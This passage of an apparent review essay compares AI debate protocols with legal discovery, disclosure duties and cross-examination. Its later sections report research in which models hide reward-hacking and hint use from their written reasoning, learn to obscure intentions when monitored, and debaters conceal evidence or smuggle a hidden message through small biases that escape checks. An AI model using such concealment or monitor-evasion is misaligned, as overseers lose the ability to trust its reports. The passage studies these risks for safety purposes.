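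| Tool | What the judge can learn | What can still mislead it |
|---|---|---|
| Running code | What a program does with a particular input | The judge may choose inputs that miss the error, or expect the wrong output |
| Searching the web or stored documents | What other sources say | The sources may be outdated, false or copied from each other |
| A solver, which tests statements in formal logic or mathematics | Whether a conclusion follows from the formal statements | The formal statements may not mean the same as the original words |
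| Inspecting files or a running application | Whether a model did what it reported doing | The judge may look in the wrong place |

Some of these judges follow a fixed rule for what to check, such as always running code if the answer contains a program. Others search only when the existing evidence seems weak, or use the result of one check to choose the next. This flexibility lets a judge follow up a surprising result, but a wrongly confident judge may never search.

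You et al. compared five judges that gather evidence or consult other models on three common benchmarks and found uneven gains. They note that these benchmarks mostly measure whether a judge agrees with existing preferences between answers, so a judge could become much better at finding evidence without scoring much higher.

Elasky and colleagues' debates would be a more direct test if the judge could run the program even once. In Kovařík and Carey's model, a single reliable check deters debaters from lying about anything the judge might examine. A critic would have less reason to invent a failing input if it expected the judge to run it. A judge that saw the program print 4 would have little basis for claiming that it prints 1, but it would still need to know that 1 was the right answer.

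### When the test itself is wrong

A test can fail a correct program. Elasky and colleagues encountered this with BigCodeBench, a widely used set of 1,140 programming tasks. In earlier debates on these tasks, judges approved 90% of the programs that failed the tests, compared with 30% when they saw only the program, so debate seemed to make judges much too lenient.

The researchers traced much of the problem to the tasks. One task was to produce a series of dates from a start date to an end date, including both. For January 1 to January 10, that makes ten dates, but the test accepted only nine. Two debaters each wrote a program that produced ten, and the judge approved both programs, but both failed the test. Another test required three files in the same folder to have the same name, which ordinary computers don't allow.

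A review that relied mostly on language models found at least one problem in 57% of the tasks. It independently flagged nine of ten faulty tasks that users had already reported, which suggests that many of the other problems are real. Faulty tests affect debate more than a judge working alone, because debaters have a reason to find them. If a faulty test rejects a sound program, a critic can truthfully say that the program will fail, and a proposer can truthfully defend it.

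An answer key can also mislead, because it checks the final answer but not the reasoning. In trial debates about mathematics, one critic approved a solution without checking the step on which the whole argument depended. The final number happened to be right, so an answer key would have marked both the solution and the critic correct.

### Links that the judge could not open

Many disputes can't be settled by running a program, so the judge has to depend on published sources. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested this situation with 121 claims about COVID-19, such as whether homemade cloth masks block fewer airborne particles than surgical masks. Either two copies of GPT-4o debated a claim for three rounds, or one copy acted as a consultant.

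The judges were 68 people in the United States. Half held mainstream views about COVID-19, and the other half were sceptics who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines or masks didn't work. All the judges answered before and after hearing the arguments, and each format produced 448 sessions.

| Judges | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
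| All | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Mainstream views | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical views | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |

Debate's advantage over consultancy was significant overall and among judges with mainstream views, but not among sceptics. The study's design also somewhat favoured debate, because the consultancies came first and the researchers then picked 51 of the 68 judges for the debates, preferring those who had engaged thoughtfully. These judges were more practised and perhaps more careful, although they started with only slightly better answers.

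To give the debaters references, the researchers collected the top 15 web search results for each claim and had GPT-4o expand the short extracts that the search engine returned. They also looked for unreliable pages, so that the side defending a false answer would have something to cite. The debaters marked their key evidence with tags and added the web address.

Rahman and colleagues describe no step for comparing the tagged words with the source. The human judges could not see the sources and had to rely on what the debaters told them. Under one set of instructions, model judges were to treat evidence as verified if it had both a tag and a web address, but a debater could meet that requirement by typing them. Even using software to match the debaters' words against their reference material would have proved little, because GPT-4o had written part of that material.

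The tags in this experiment were much weaker than the labels on Khan and colleagues' quotations, but accuracy still rose by about 7 points. The judges already answered more than 60% of the questions correctly, and they also heard contrary evidence, which was the most common persuasive tactic in the debates. Judges with mainstream views switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 8.6% of debates, compared with 22.9% of consultancies.

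A model with references can be very persuasive when nobody opposes it. In the consultancies, judges who started with the right answer kept it only 49.3% of the time when the consultant argued for the wrong one. It isn't clear how much the references contributed, because every consultant and debater had them. To find out, researchers could replace one side's references with invented or irrelevant ones and leave its arguments unchanged, much as Khan and colleagues swapped the labels on quotations. If the verdicts stayed the same, the judges would be responding to the appearance of evidence.

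### Court cases that don't exist

In the American case *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), lawyers for an injured airline passenger filed a brief citing several court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. The airline's lawyers searched for the decisions and couldn't find them. One of the passenger's lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real, and it had answered that it was. When the judge demanded copies of the decisions, the passenger's lawyers filed text that ChatGPT had written.

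The judge then contacted the appeals court that had supposedly decided one of the cases, and its clerk found no record of it. The clerk's records did not depend on either side, whereas asking ChatGPT had only produced more testimony from the same source. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000.

By the end of 2025, a database kept by the legal researcher Damien Charlotin listed more than 500 court decisions worldwide involving material invented by AI. It covers only cases in which someone noticed the invented material and a court commented on it. Most of the decisions involve false citations, which are unusually easy to check because courts keep official records of their decisions. Looking up a citation quickly shows whether the case exists, but someone has to read the case to learn whether it supports the lawyer's argument.

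### Debating over the same search results

Genuine sources can still give an incomplete picture. *Debating Truth* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a claim that 52% of Nigeria's population lives in urban areas. A fact-checking system rejected the claim because one page gave a figure of 36%. That figure was from 2008, and the same search had found a newer page that supported 52%. An opponent would have had good reason to quote the newer page.

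In DebateCV, a system built by He and colleagues, two models argue over a claim using the same evidence. A third model, the moderator, decides whether the evidence supports the claim, refutes it, conflicts or is insufficient. The researchers tested the system on 500 claims that professional fact-checkers had already investigated. The debaters received either the evidence the fact-checkers had used, evidence from an automatic search, or no evidence.

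| System | Fact-checkers' evidence | Automatic search | No evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| One GPT-4o model | 64.2% | 52.2% | 34.4% |
| Two GPT-4o models cooperating | 75.2% | 57.0% | 40.6% |
| Debate with a GPT-4o moderator | 75.8% | 57.4% | 41.6% |
| One Llama 3.1 model trained for the task | 80.4% | 70.2% | 57.6% |
| Debate with a trained Llama 3.1 moderator | 83.4% | 72.0% | 65.0% |

Debate did much better than a single untrained model, but hardly better than two cooperating models. Among the trained systems, debate added 3 points with the fact-checkers' evidence and 1.8 with the search results. The quality of the evidence mattered more. Even the best system lost 11.4 points when search results replaced the fact-checkers' evidence, and the debaters could do little about a page the search missed.

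The trained moderator was right 65% of the time with no evidence. The debaters may have remembered some of the facts, and the moderator may have learned from training which verdicts were most common. Either way, much of the accuracy of a system that cites sources may come from something other than those sources.

One claim in the test was that New Zealand's abortion law doesn't require medical care for babies born alive after an abortion. A single model accepted the claim because it had read that proposed amendments to create this duty had failed. The debater arguing against the claim quoted the existing law, which already imposed the duty, and explained that the amendments had failed because they were redundant.

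Opposing arguments can also make a settled question look uncertain. Before training, the Llama moderator reported conflicting evidence for 26.2% of the claims whose correct verdict was something else, about twice the rate of a single model. Training cut this to 1.5%. The result complicates Bowman's rule that a judge should stay at 50–50 without proof. Debaters always disagree, so a judge may stay there merely because of the disagreement and not because evidence is missing.

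DebateCV fixes its evidence before the debate begins. Some newer systems in You and colleagues' survey keep searching while they compare the arguments for and against a claim, and stop when one side is far enough ahead. They may therefore find a page that the initial search missed. But if the first few pages all favour one side, the system may stop before it finds a page that would have changed the verdict.

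A judge who can open every source may still not understand what the sources imply. In the 2023 talk, Bowman described a set of questions in biology, physics and chemistry that specialists could answer. Scientists from other fields did poorly on them, even after searching the web for half an hour or more. One question depended partly on knowing which chemical would be bright yellow, a detail that papers about the chemical might not mention. For questions like these, a debater has to find the sources and explain what they mean, and the judge can look up only some of the steps in that explanation.

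## Duties to disclose evidence, in court and in debate

A judge can run a program or open a source only if someone has provided it or the judge knows where to look. In many disputes, the most useful document is in the files of the party it would hurt. Courts deal with this through discovery, which lets one party compel another to hand over documents and answer questions before trial.

### Asking for documents and answers

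If the bank sued Hall's furniture company in federal court to recover its loan, the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure would apply. Elias, Muller, Rantanen and colleagues (2026) reprint the relevant part as *Title V. Disclosures and Discovery (Rules 26-37)*.

The two sides first meet to plan discovery. Within 14 days of that meeting, each must normally name the witnesses and hand over or describe the documents that it "may use to support its claims or defenses". The bank must also show how it calculated its losses. These initial disclosures won't reveal Hall's email about moving the March orders, because the company doesn't want to use it.

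The bank therefore has to request all messages about when to record the February and March orders. It can do this in one request, since a request may cover a whole category if it describes the category clearly enough. The company has 30 days to respond. If it objects, it must say whether it is holding anything back because of the objection. The company must produce documents either in the order it normally keeps them or sorted to match the request, which makes it harder to hide one email among thousands.

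The bank can also send up to 25 written questions, such as who decided when to record the orders, and the company must answer them under oath. It can ask the company to admit that the email is genuine. If the company doesn't reply within 30 days, the court treats the email as genuine for the rest of the lawsuit. If the company refuses to admit it and the bank later proves the email is genuine, the company usually pays the cost of proving it.

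The next step is depositions, in which lawyers question witnesses under oath before the trial. Each side can normally take ten, and a deposition can last at most one seven-hour day. A lawyer can object to a question, but the witness must usually answer anyway. The bank can also depose the company itself. The company then chooses someone to speak for it, who must testify about everything the company knows or can reasonably find out, so it can't avoid questions by sending an employee who knows nothing.

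The auditors are not part of the lawsuit, so the bank would need a subpoena to get the letters they wrote to Hall. Under *Rule 45. Subpoena*, the bank's lawyer can sign one without asking a judge. The auditors may object, and the court must cancel or narrow a subpoena that places an undue burden on them. If they ignore the subpoena without an adequate excuse, the court can hold them in contempt.

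### What a party may keep back

Discovery covers only material that is relevant and proportional to the needs of the case. Courts weigh the burden of a search against its likely benefit, and consider the money at stake, the parties' resources and which of them has better access to the information. A request for every email that any employee sent in ten years would probably fail.

Privilege protects some material completely, most importantly confidential legal advice. A party that withholds a privileged document must still describe it well enough for the other side to assess the claim of privilege. The bank might learn that Hall wrote to the company's lawyer on March 3 about the loan, but not what Hall wrote.

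The rules also let a litigant shop for a favourable expert. An expert who will testify must usually give the other side a report stating every opinion, the facts considered and the fee. But a litigant can rarely question an expert whom the other side hired only to help prepare its case. The furniture company could consult three accountants and call the one who approved its books, and the bank might never hear from the other two. In Kim's model the expert hides unfavourable evidence, but here the litigant can hide it by choosing among honest experts.

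### Penalties for hiding or destroying evidence

A lawyer must sign each response to a discovery request and correct it after learning that it was materially incomplete. If the bank suspects that something is missing, it can ask the court to order the company to produce it. The court must treat an evasive answer as a failure to answer, and the side that loses the dispute over the order usually pays the other side's costs of arguing it.

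If the company disobeys the order, the court can treat the disputed fact as proved, stop the company from defending certain claims, or give the bank a judgment outright. A milder penalty bars a party from using evidence that it failed to disclose. That penalty discourages surprises at trial, but it doesn't discourage a party from hiding a document that hurts its own case, because the party never meant to use it.

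When a party loses electronic evidence, the court's response depends partly on whether the loss was deliberate. Suppose the company should have kept Hall's emails for the lawsuit but let its system delete them, and nobody can recover them. If the loss harms the bank's case, the court can take steps to repair the harm. But it must find that the company meant to deprive the bank of the emails before it can tell jurors to presume they were unfavourable to the company. The article *Rule 37(e)* (2015) explains that some federal appeals courts had previously allowed this presumption after negligence, and that the new requirement does not apply to physical evidence.

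The distinction makes sense if the presumption is meant to be accurate, because a company that deliberately deletes emails probably expects them to hurt its case, while accidental loss reveals little about what they contained.

### England's duty to volunteer bad news

Under standard disclosure, the ordinary procedure in English courts, each party must, without waiting for a request, search for and list documents that damage its own case or help its opponent's, as well as those it relies on.

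In the Business and Property Courts, which hear most large commercial disputes, Practice Direction 57AD sets a separate duty to disclose known adverse documents, even if the court never orders a search. These are documents that a party already knows it has or had, and that contradict its version of events or support its opponent's. A company must also check with the people who were responsible for the events in question, including, where it reasonably can, those who have left.

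If the bank sued in London and the new finance director knew about Hall's email, the company would have to hand it over without being asked, while an American company would have to produce it in response to a well-drafted request. The English duty matters most when the opponent doesn't know what to ask for. But in both systems the party the document would hurt usually does the searching, and a company that knows about a damaging email can break either rule if it thinks nobody will find out.

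### What prosecutors must disclose

American prosecutors have a constitutional duty, dating from *Brady v. Maryland* (1963), to disclose some evidence without a request. As FindLaw summarises the case, John Brady admitted taking part in a crime but said that a companion had done the killing. The prosecution didn't tell Brady's lawyer that it had a statement in which the companion admitted to the murder. The Supreme Court held that suppressing evidence favourable to the accused violates due process if the evidence is material to guilt or punishment, even if the prosecutor acted in good faith. Brady won a new hearing on punishment but not on guilt, because the companion's confession would not have reduced Brady's offence below first-degree murder.

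Evidence is material if there is a "reasonable probability", which can be less than 50%, that disclosing it would have changed the outcome. In *Kyles v. Whitley* (1995), the U.S. Supreme Court added that courts must consider the combined effect of everything the prosecution withheld. Suppose prosecutors in Hall's criminal case hid both a lenient deal with Ortiz and an earlier statement in which Ortiz called the change a clerical error. Either might seem minor by itself, but together they could lead jurors to disbelieve the main witness. The court also made prosecutors responsible for favourable evidence that the police never passed on to them.

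The materiality test requires prosecutors to predict before a trial whether a court would later think a piece of evidence mattered. They make this prediction while wanting to win, and only they know what the defence hasn't seen. *The Brady Materiality Standard* (Garrett and Gershowitz, 2026) quotes Justice Thurgood Marshall's objection that the test invites prosecutors "to gamble". A prosecutor who withholds an item of doubtful importance may never be caught, and if the item does come out, a court may decide that it wouldn't have mattered.

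Garrett and Gershowitz's figures support Marshall's concern. Courts found a violation in 81 (10%) of the 808 rulings in their database on alleged *Brady* violations from 2015 to 2019. In more than 100 others, courts agreed that the prosecution had withheld favourable evidence but held that it was not material. In 77% of those cases, the evidence would only have made a witness less believable. This evidence included more than 20 undisclosed plea agreements and five cases of payments to witnesses.

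In nearly 10% of the rulings against materiality, the court considered only how strong the evidence of guilt had seemed at trial. Garrett and Gershowitz call this an incorrect use of the test. It is also partly circular, since a witness can seem convincing at trial because the defence didn't know about their deal with the prosecution.

### How often concealment contributes to wrongful convictions

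The National Registry of Exonerations found that officials had concealed evidence favourable to the defendant in 44% of American exonerations, according to *Government Misconduct & Convicting the Innocent*, a summary by the Innocence Project of Texas. This was the most common kind of official misconduct. The Registry's *2024 Annual Report* lists the same failure in 95 of that year's 147 exonerations, or 65%.

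These percentages may be too high or too low for wrongful convictions in general. Finding a hidden file is one way to win an exoneration, so cases with hidden files may be more likely to enter the registry, but hidden files that nobody has found go uncounted. The figures still show that parties who control the evidence often break a legal duty to disclose it, even one backed by the Constitution.

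### An opponent with the same files

Debaters in AI experiments usually have no duty to disclose anything. In the debates Michael and colleagues ran, each side could leave out whatever it liked. The protocol relied on the opponent, who had the same story and could quote what the other side left out.

When equal access works, it avoids many of the problems of discovery. Nobody has to know what to ask for or trust an adversary to search its own files. But the opponent must find the missing item, have a reason to show it, and get a turn to do so.

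A shared story meets these conditions fairly well. It is short enough to read in full, and a debater gains by quoting a line that hurts the other side. Michael and colleagues found that honest debaters still missed important evidence in nearly half of the debates that ended in a wrong verdict. In a quarter of the debates with wrong verdicts, the judge stopped after a single round. The debaters wrote their opening statements without seeing each other's, so neither had yet had a chance to correct the other. In another 8%, the judge changed sides and ended the debate before anyone could answer the new reasoning.

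The scoring rule penalized these judges only slightly for another round. A judge who was 80% sure would have gained from any round likely to leave them more than about 83% sure. Michael and colleagues suggest requiring at least one more round after the first or after a change of mind.

In consultancies, judges sometimes drew out the right passage by questioning carefully, but they said consultancies were considerably harder to judge than debates.

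Equal access becomes less useful when there is too much material to read. Suppose 20,000 studies bear on a medical question, and a debater has found one that refutes its own claim but doesn't mention it. The opponent can search the same studies, but if it has time to open only 400 and doesn't know which ones matter, it has a 2% chance of finding the right one.

A debater may find it harder to hide a study when its opponent is a copy of the same model. If the two use the same search terms, they are likely to find the same studies, though they will probably also overlook the same ones.

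A disclosure rule could keep debaters from hiding studies they have found. If software recorded every page each debater opened and gave the list to its opponent, the opponent would only have to check a few hundred studies. This resembles discovery in court, except that the party with something to hide no longer decides what to hand over. A debater trained under such a rule might learn not to open studies whose titles suggest they would hurt its case, much as a cautious executive avoids putting things in writing.

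Equal access fails completely when the disputed fact exists only inside one model. Suppose the question is whether an AI system recommended a supplier because the supplier was the cheapest or because the system had earlier been instructed to favour it. Another copy of the system can compare prices, but it can't look up why the first copy made its choice. It can say what it would have done in the same position, but that is only more testimony, from a source that may have the same faults. Courts have a similar problem with Hall's intentions, so they examine what Hall wrote, said and did. An AI system may leave more evidence than a person does, because developers can store its written reasoning and the numbers inside it.

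### Letting the judge demand more of the text

The mildest form of compelled disclosure would let a judge ask for the text around a quotation. In court, an opponent has to ask for the missing part of a document. In an AI debate, software could answer the judge's request directly, so the debater could not refuse or choose where the extract ends.

The judge could also request something more like a document search. After reading the quotation "he was the murderer", the judge could ask the software for every sentence in the story that contains "murderer" or "killed". The search might find a confession three pages later that neither the quotation nor the surrounding text would reveal. It would miss a confession that uses neither word, such as "I put the pillow over his face".

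Such requests would help most in a consultancy, where no opponent can supply the missing passage. But they also let the judge see more of the text. A judge who can demand all of it no longer needs the debaters to find evidence, so the experiment no longer tests whether debate helps someone who can't read the whole source. That would hardly matter in practical use, where the aim is a correct verdict.

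### Reading a debater's private reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. A judge who could read this text might find a debater's plan to avoid a damaging passage. Letting the judge read it would go further than civil discovery, because even when a court orders a party to hand over trial-preparation material, it must protect the lawyers' mental impressions and theories.

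A model's written reasoning doesn't always show what influenced its answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic added hints about the answer to multiple-choice questions and examined the cases where the hint changed a model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned using the hint in 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek R1's did in 39%. The researchers also trained models on tasks with a loophole that earned a reward without the right answer. The models used the loophole almost every time, but in most of these tasks their reasoning mentioned it in less than 2% of cases.

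Written reasoning is still often useful. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI had one model monitor another for cheating on programming tasks. The monitor caught much more cheating when it could read the other model's reasoning than when it saw only the actions. *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control Their Chains of Thought* (2026) found that models were much worse at following instructions about how to write their reasoning than similar instructions about their final answers, which suggests that they could not easily hide their plans on request.

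Training could remove this advantage. When Baker and colleagues penalised a model for reasoning that revealed an intention to cheat, it learned to leave the intention out of its reasoning and often kept cheating. AI debate could apply the same pressure without anyone intending it. If the judge reads a debater's reasoning and the verdict determines the reward, a debater that writes "page 12 contradicts me" will tend to lose, so training will favour debaters that don't write such things down.

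The US Supreme Court gave a similar reason for protecting lawyers' notes in *Hickman v. Taylor* (1947). It warned that lawyers would write much less down if opponents could demand their notes. For AI debate, the lesson may be to hide the debaters' reasoning from any judge whose verdict trains them, and let a separate auditor read it. The auditor could then report concealment to the developers, but they would lose the benefit of this separation if they used the reports to penalize debaters in training.

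### Inspecting a debater's internals

*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) describes a debate between two copies of a model, Alice and Bob, before a human judge. Each can question earlier versions of the other and examine the other's internal workings with transparency tools, which are software that helps people interpret what happens inside a model. This resembles letting a party to a lawsuit search the other side's files without waiting for the other side to produce them. Alice can win by showing the judge evidence that Bob is being deceptive or planning something catastrophic.

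Hubinger names several difficulties. One debater has to defend an answer that it thinks less likely, so the rules must allow some insincere argument while forbidding dangerous deception. Hubinger suggests requiring debaters to care only about the current debate, but thinks this might be hard to enforce. The debaters must also learn how to inspect each other, what to look for, and that inspection can win a debate. Teaching them to recognise deception seems to require examples of deceptive models, which the developers are trying not to create. Discussing a related proposal, Hubinger adds that a deceptive model might try to fool the inspection tools.

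Research since then has made inspection more realistic, though still incomplete. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One set of internal features estimated the total while another worked out its last digit. When asked how it had found the answer, the model described the school method of carrying the 1, which the researchers' tools showed was wrong. But the researchers reported that their method satisfyingly explained only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

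Simpler tools detect one property at a time. For *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues trained a detector on the internal activity of Llama 3.3 70B. When set to raise a false alarm on 1% of ordinary conversations, the detector caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive responses in their tests, but they thought it was not yet a robust defence.

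Such a detector would be awkward to use in a debate. If it reacts to insincere argument, it will flag whichever debater is defending the answer the model doesn't believe, whether or not that debater is hiding evidence. The judge would learn from this which answer the model believes, which would help if the model is right but mislead the judge if it is mistaken.

The judge also has to understand the result. If Alice says that a pattern in Bob's internals shows an intention to deceive, software may be able to confirm that the pattern is there. But few human judges could infer on their own whether it shows that intention. They would need error rates from tests on similar models, much as the draft rule on machine-generated evidence would have required for an AI system's output in court.

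### Accurate reports that carry a second message

All these forms of disclosure are meant to keep a debater from winning with the wrong answer. In *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) consider a debater that defends the right answer and also uses the debate to convey something else. In their example, the debate is about whether a bridge is unsafe. The debater can prove that it is, while choosing evidence that subtly suggests neglected maintenance caused the damage. The judge may then form an opinion about who was to blame, although nobody asked for one.

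A search problem in the paper shows how this can happen without any false statements. A program must find any one of several marked entries in a long list. The program might look slightly more often in the first half of the list when some hidden fact is true, and in the second half when it is false. Every answer it gives will still be correct, but someone who sees where the answers come from can guess the hidden fact with better than even odds.

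The main result concerns a mathematical version of debate that Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed in 2024. The question is whether a long computation, some of whose steps may consult human judgement, will probably output "yes". The debate goes through the computation one step at a time:

1. Debater A reports the probability that the next step produces a 1.
2. Debater B, the cross-examiner, makes its own estimate and can challenge A's if the two are too far apart.
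3. If B challenges, the judge samples that one step many times and rules for or against A.
4. If B accepts, the debaters use A's probability to draw a 0 or 1 at random, and move to the next step.

If B never challenges, the judge accepts the final output. The judge therefore has to examine at most one step of a computation that may have millions.

B's estimates are also slightly wrong by chance, so the protocol must tolerate small differences, which A can exploit. In the model, A knows a hidden fact unrelated to the question, and raises every estimate by Δ if the fact is true or lowers it by Δ if it is false. The size of the tolerance depends on a number d, which is at least 150 and is larger when small errors can affect the final output more strongly. Holland and colleagues prove that if Δ is below 1/(16d), A's chance of winning stays within about 1.3 percentage points of the probability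 that the computation outputs "yes".

With d at 150, the bias must be smaller than about 0.04 percentage points per step. Each step reveals little, but over T steps a bias of Δ per step adds about ΔT to the expected number of 1s, while random variation grows only with the square root of T. The bias therefore starts to stand out when Δ²T approaches 1. Holland and colleagues show that the transcript's information about the hidden fact grows at least in proportion to Δ²T, until it reveals a substantial share of what there was to learn. For a bias of 0.04 percentage points, Δ²T reaches 1 after about 6 million steps, and halving the bias quadruples that number.

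The theorem measures how much the transcript reveals about the hidden fact, not how far it changes the beliefs of the judge, who might never notice the pattern. The information is also true, since A's bias depends on whether the fact really holds. A debater could instead bias every estimate toward blaming maintenance, whatever the truth, and stay within the same tolerance. A judge who understood this strategy would learn nothing from the bias, but a less suspicious judge could be misled. The paper does not analyse that case, but it cites other work from 2026 in which language models manipulated beliefs without relying on outright falsehoods.

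"Honest" also has a limited meaning here. Every answer in the search problem is strictly true, while each of A's estimates in the debate is slightly false by design but close enough to pass the check.

Holland and colleagues propose letting B challenge the average of A's errors over a window of recent steps. Averaging over many steps tends to cancel out chance errors but not a constant bias. With a window of W steps, a debater whose bias is at least 1/(d√W) wins at most 1 time in 150, and an unbiased debater with a correct claim still wins at least 60% of the time. The window must be longer than 256 steps for this guarantee to cover any of the previously safe biases.

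A longer window catches smaller biases but gives the judge more to check. Settling one disputed step already takes more than 19 million samples when d is 150. That doesn't affect the proof, but it would be impractical if each sample were a question to a person. The check also detects only consistent drift, so a debater could probably avoid it by raising some estimates and lowering others in a pattern that its intended reader knows, with the errors averaging out to zero.

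An ordinary opponent would have little reason to object to the selective evidence about the bridge. Equal access gives it every document it would need to correct the impression that evidence gives, but the rules of the debate reward it only for persuading the judge that the bridge is safe, and who neglected the maintenance makes no difference to that.

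## Cross-examination of witnesses and of AI debaters

A judge who suspected that the evidence about the bridge pointed to neglected maintenance could ask the debater whether it did. The reply would only be more testimony, but it would commit the debater to an answer. Trials make heavy use of such questions in cross-examination, when a lawyer questions a witness called by the other side, usually to give the jury reasons to doubt the witness's account.

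### A witness who told it differently before

A witness who is wrong may have seen the event poorly, remembered it badly, used a word differently from the jury, or lied. Cross-examination can test for all of these. In American courts, the cross-examining lawyer may ask leading questions, which suggest the answer ("You never spoke to the bank, did you?"), and may raise anything that bears on the witness's credibility, such as a deal with prosecutors.

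Suppose Ortiz, the sales manager, testifies that moving the March orders was Hall's idea and that Ortiz first heard of it in Hall's email. Hall's lawyer asks, "Wasn't it your idea?" Ortiz says no. The jury has learned almost nothing, because a lawyer's question isn't evidence and an honest witness would have given the same answer.

Now suppose Ortiz gave a deposition in the bank's lawsuit a year earlier and said under oath, "I asked Hall that morning if we could count the March orders early." Hall's lawyer can use the transcript as follows:

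1. The lawyer has Ortiz repeat today's account and rule out exceptions, such as an earlier conversation or message.
2. Ortiz confirms having sworn to tell the truth at the deposition.
3. The lawyer reads out the earlier answer and asks Ortiz to explain it.

The order matters because if Ortiz saw the transcript first, Ortiz could say that the two had talked that morning but that Hall had raised the subject. Rule 613 of the Federal Rules of Evidence lets a lawyer ask about an earlier statement without first showing it to the witness. Ortiz must normally get a chance to explain the statement before the lawyer brings in other proof of it. Lawyers call this kind of attack on a witness's credibility impeachment.

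The transcript lets the jury check that Ortiz has sworn to two accounts that can't both be true, but not which one is false. An email from Ortiz that morning asking to move the orders would help more, since it wouldn't depend on what Ortiz remembered or chose to say later. But it would show only who raised the idea, and Hall could still have adopted it to deceive the bank.

### Flaws that honest answers don't reveal

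Jurors can easily see a contradiction, but a badly designed study is harder to recognize because the expert who relies on it can answer every question truthfully. Suppose an expert cites interviews with employees, and the lawyer asks whether the interviewers knew which result the researchers expected. The expert says yes. That knowledge could have distorted the interviews, but the answer contradicts nothing in the record, and a juror who doesn't know why it matters will probably ignore it.

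The psychologist Margaret Kovera and colleagues have tested whether cross-examination helps jurors notice flawed research methods. *Expert Evidence*, Kovera's summary of the research, reports that it did not seem to make them more sensitive to such flaws in a 1999 experiment about a hostile work environment. In a real trial, the lawyer might not know what to ask, because Kovera's group found that attorneys, like jurors, were poor at identifying flawed research. The group also found that judges were as likely to admit flawed research as sound research.

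Opposing experts did identify the flaws when asked to testify, but jurors then became more sceptical of expert evidence in general, rather than more sensitive to its quality. Suppose 70% of jurors accept an expert's conclusion whether the study behind it is sound or flawed. Greater sensitivity would lower only the figure for the flawed study. General scepticism might lower both figures to 50%, so a party with a sound study would lose as much support as a party with a flawed one. According to Kovera's summary, seeing two experts disagree led jurors to think of experts as hired guns and to assume that scientists had reached no consensus.

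AI debate always presents the judge with two opposed experts, so it could have the same effect. This may have happened in He and colleagues' fact-checking debates, where the untrained moderator too often reported that the evidence conflicted.

Some courts in Australia and Canada let the experts question each other. The two experts first write a joint report on what they agree on, then testify together about the rest. The questions then at least come from people who know where a study is likely to be weak. Kovera's group had run three studies of the practice but had no results to report in the summary.

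### Asking before showing the evidence

Police can use the same order of questions as Hall's lawyer. *Improving professional observers' veracity judgments* (Sandham, 2020) describes a technique called the strategic use of evidence, in which the interviewer withholds what the police know, lets the suspect give an uninterrupted account, and then asks specific questions.

Suppose an entry log shows that Ortiz visited the finance office on the day of the email. If an interviewer starts with the log, Ortiz can give an innocent explanation, such as dropping off a form. But if the interviewer first asks where Ortiz went that day, Ortiz may claim never to have left the sales floor, which the log contradicts. Holding the log back helps because, as *Police officers' use of evidence to elicit admissions* explains, guilty suspects who don't know what evidence the police have tend to deny things that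 it shows, while innocent suspects are usually forthcoming.

Hartwig, Granhag and Strömwall (2006), in *Strategic Use of Evidence During Police Interviews*, tested the technique by having 82 police trainees interview 82 mock suspects, some of whom lied. Trainees who had learned the technique correctly judged whether a suspect was lying in 85.4% of cases, compared with 56.1% for those who hadn't. Liars also contradicted the evidence more often when an interviewer trained in the technique questioned them, which supports the explanation.

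This effect is large, but it comes from a single experiment with mock suspects. At least one later experiment, in which suspects lied about their plans instead of their past actions, found a smaller gain that may have been due to chance. The skill seems teachable. Li, Granhag and colleagues report preliminary evidence that practice on suspects played by a language model carries over to mock interviews (*Using Large Language Model Based AI Suspects to Train Strategic Use of Evidence*, accepted October 2025).

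The technique depends on the suspect not knowing the evidence. Discovery reveals much of the evidence before a civil trial, and in most AI debates no evidence is hidden because both debaters have the same files. A debater that has read the whole story can make its answers consistent with every line its opponent might quote, but it can't know in advance which of its claims the opponent will attack.

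### Questioning an earlier copy

*Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate* (2020), by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes a form of cross-examination based on this second kind of ignorance. Their team at OpenAI had people debate short physics puzzles, with one debater arguing honestly for the right answer and the other dishonestly for a wrong one. The team wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes.

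Free-form debates did not work reliably, even with capable judges who spent about an hour on them. The dishonest debater could ignore awkward questions, pretend not to understand them or change the subject. The team then made the debaters narrow each dispute to one claim at a time, but the dishonest debater changed the meaning of a term whenever the honest debater attacked it.

In one example, an iceberg with an air bubble inside floats in a tub of water. The dishonest debater argues that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so the tub overflows. "Displacement" means the volume the iceberg takes up below the waterline, but it's unclear whether that includes the bubble.

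For example, suppose the iceberg has 100 litres of ice, weighing 92 kilograms, and a 5-litre bubble below the waterline. A floating object pushes aside its own weight of water, so the iceberg displaces 92 litres: 87 litres of ice and the 5-litre bubble. When the air escapes and water fills the hole, the iceberg sinks until 92 litres of ice are below the waterline, so the water level in the tub stays the same.

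| Meaning of "the iceberg's displacement" | Before | After | Does it increase? | Would an increase make the tub overflow? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ice only | 87 litres | 92 litres | Yes | No, because the ice only replaces the air |
| Ice and air | 92 litres | 92 litres | No | Yes, if the tub were full |

The argument works only if one meaning has a "yes" in both of the last two columns, and neither does. If the honest debater denies that displacement increases, the dishonest one can claim to have meant the ice. If the honest debater denies that the tub would overflow, the dishonest one can claim to have meant the ice and the air. The honest debater could explain the switch to the judge, but Barnes and colleagues found that this didn't work reliably within the 250-character limit.

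Cross-examination prevents the switch:

1. The dishonest debater makes its argument.
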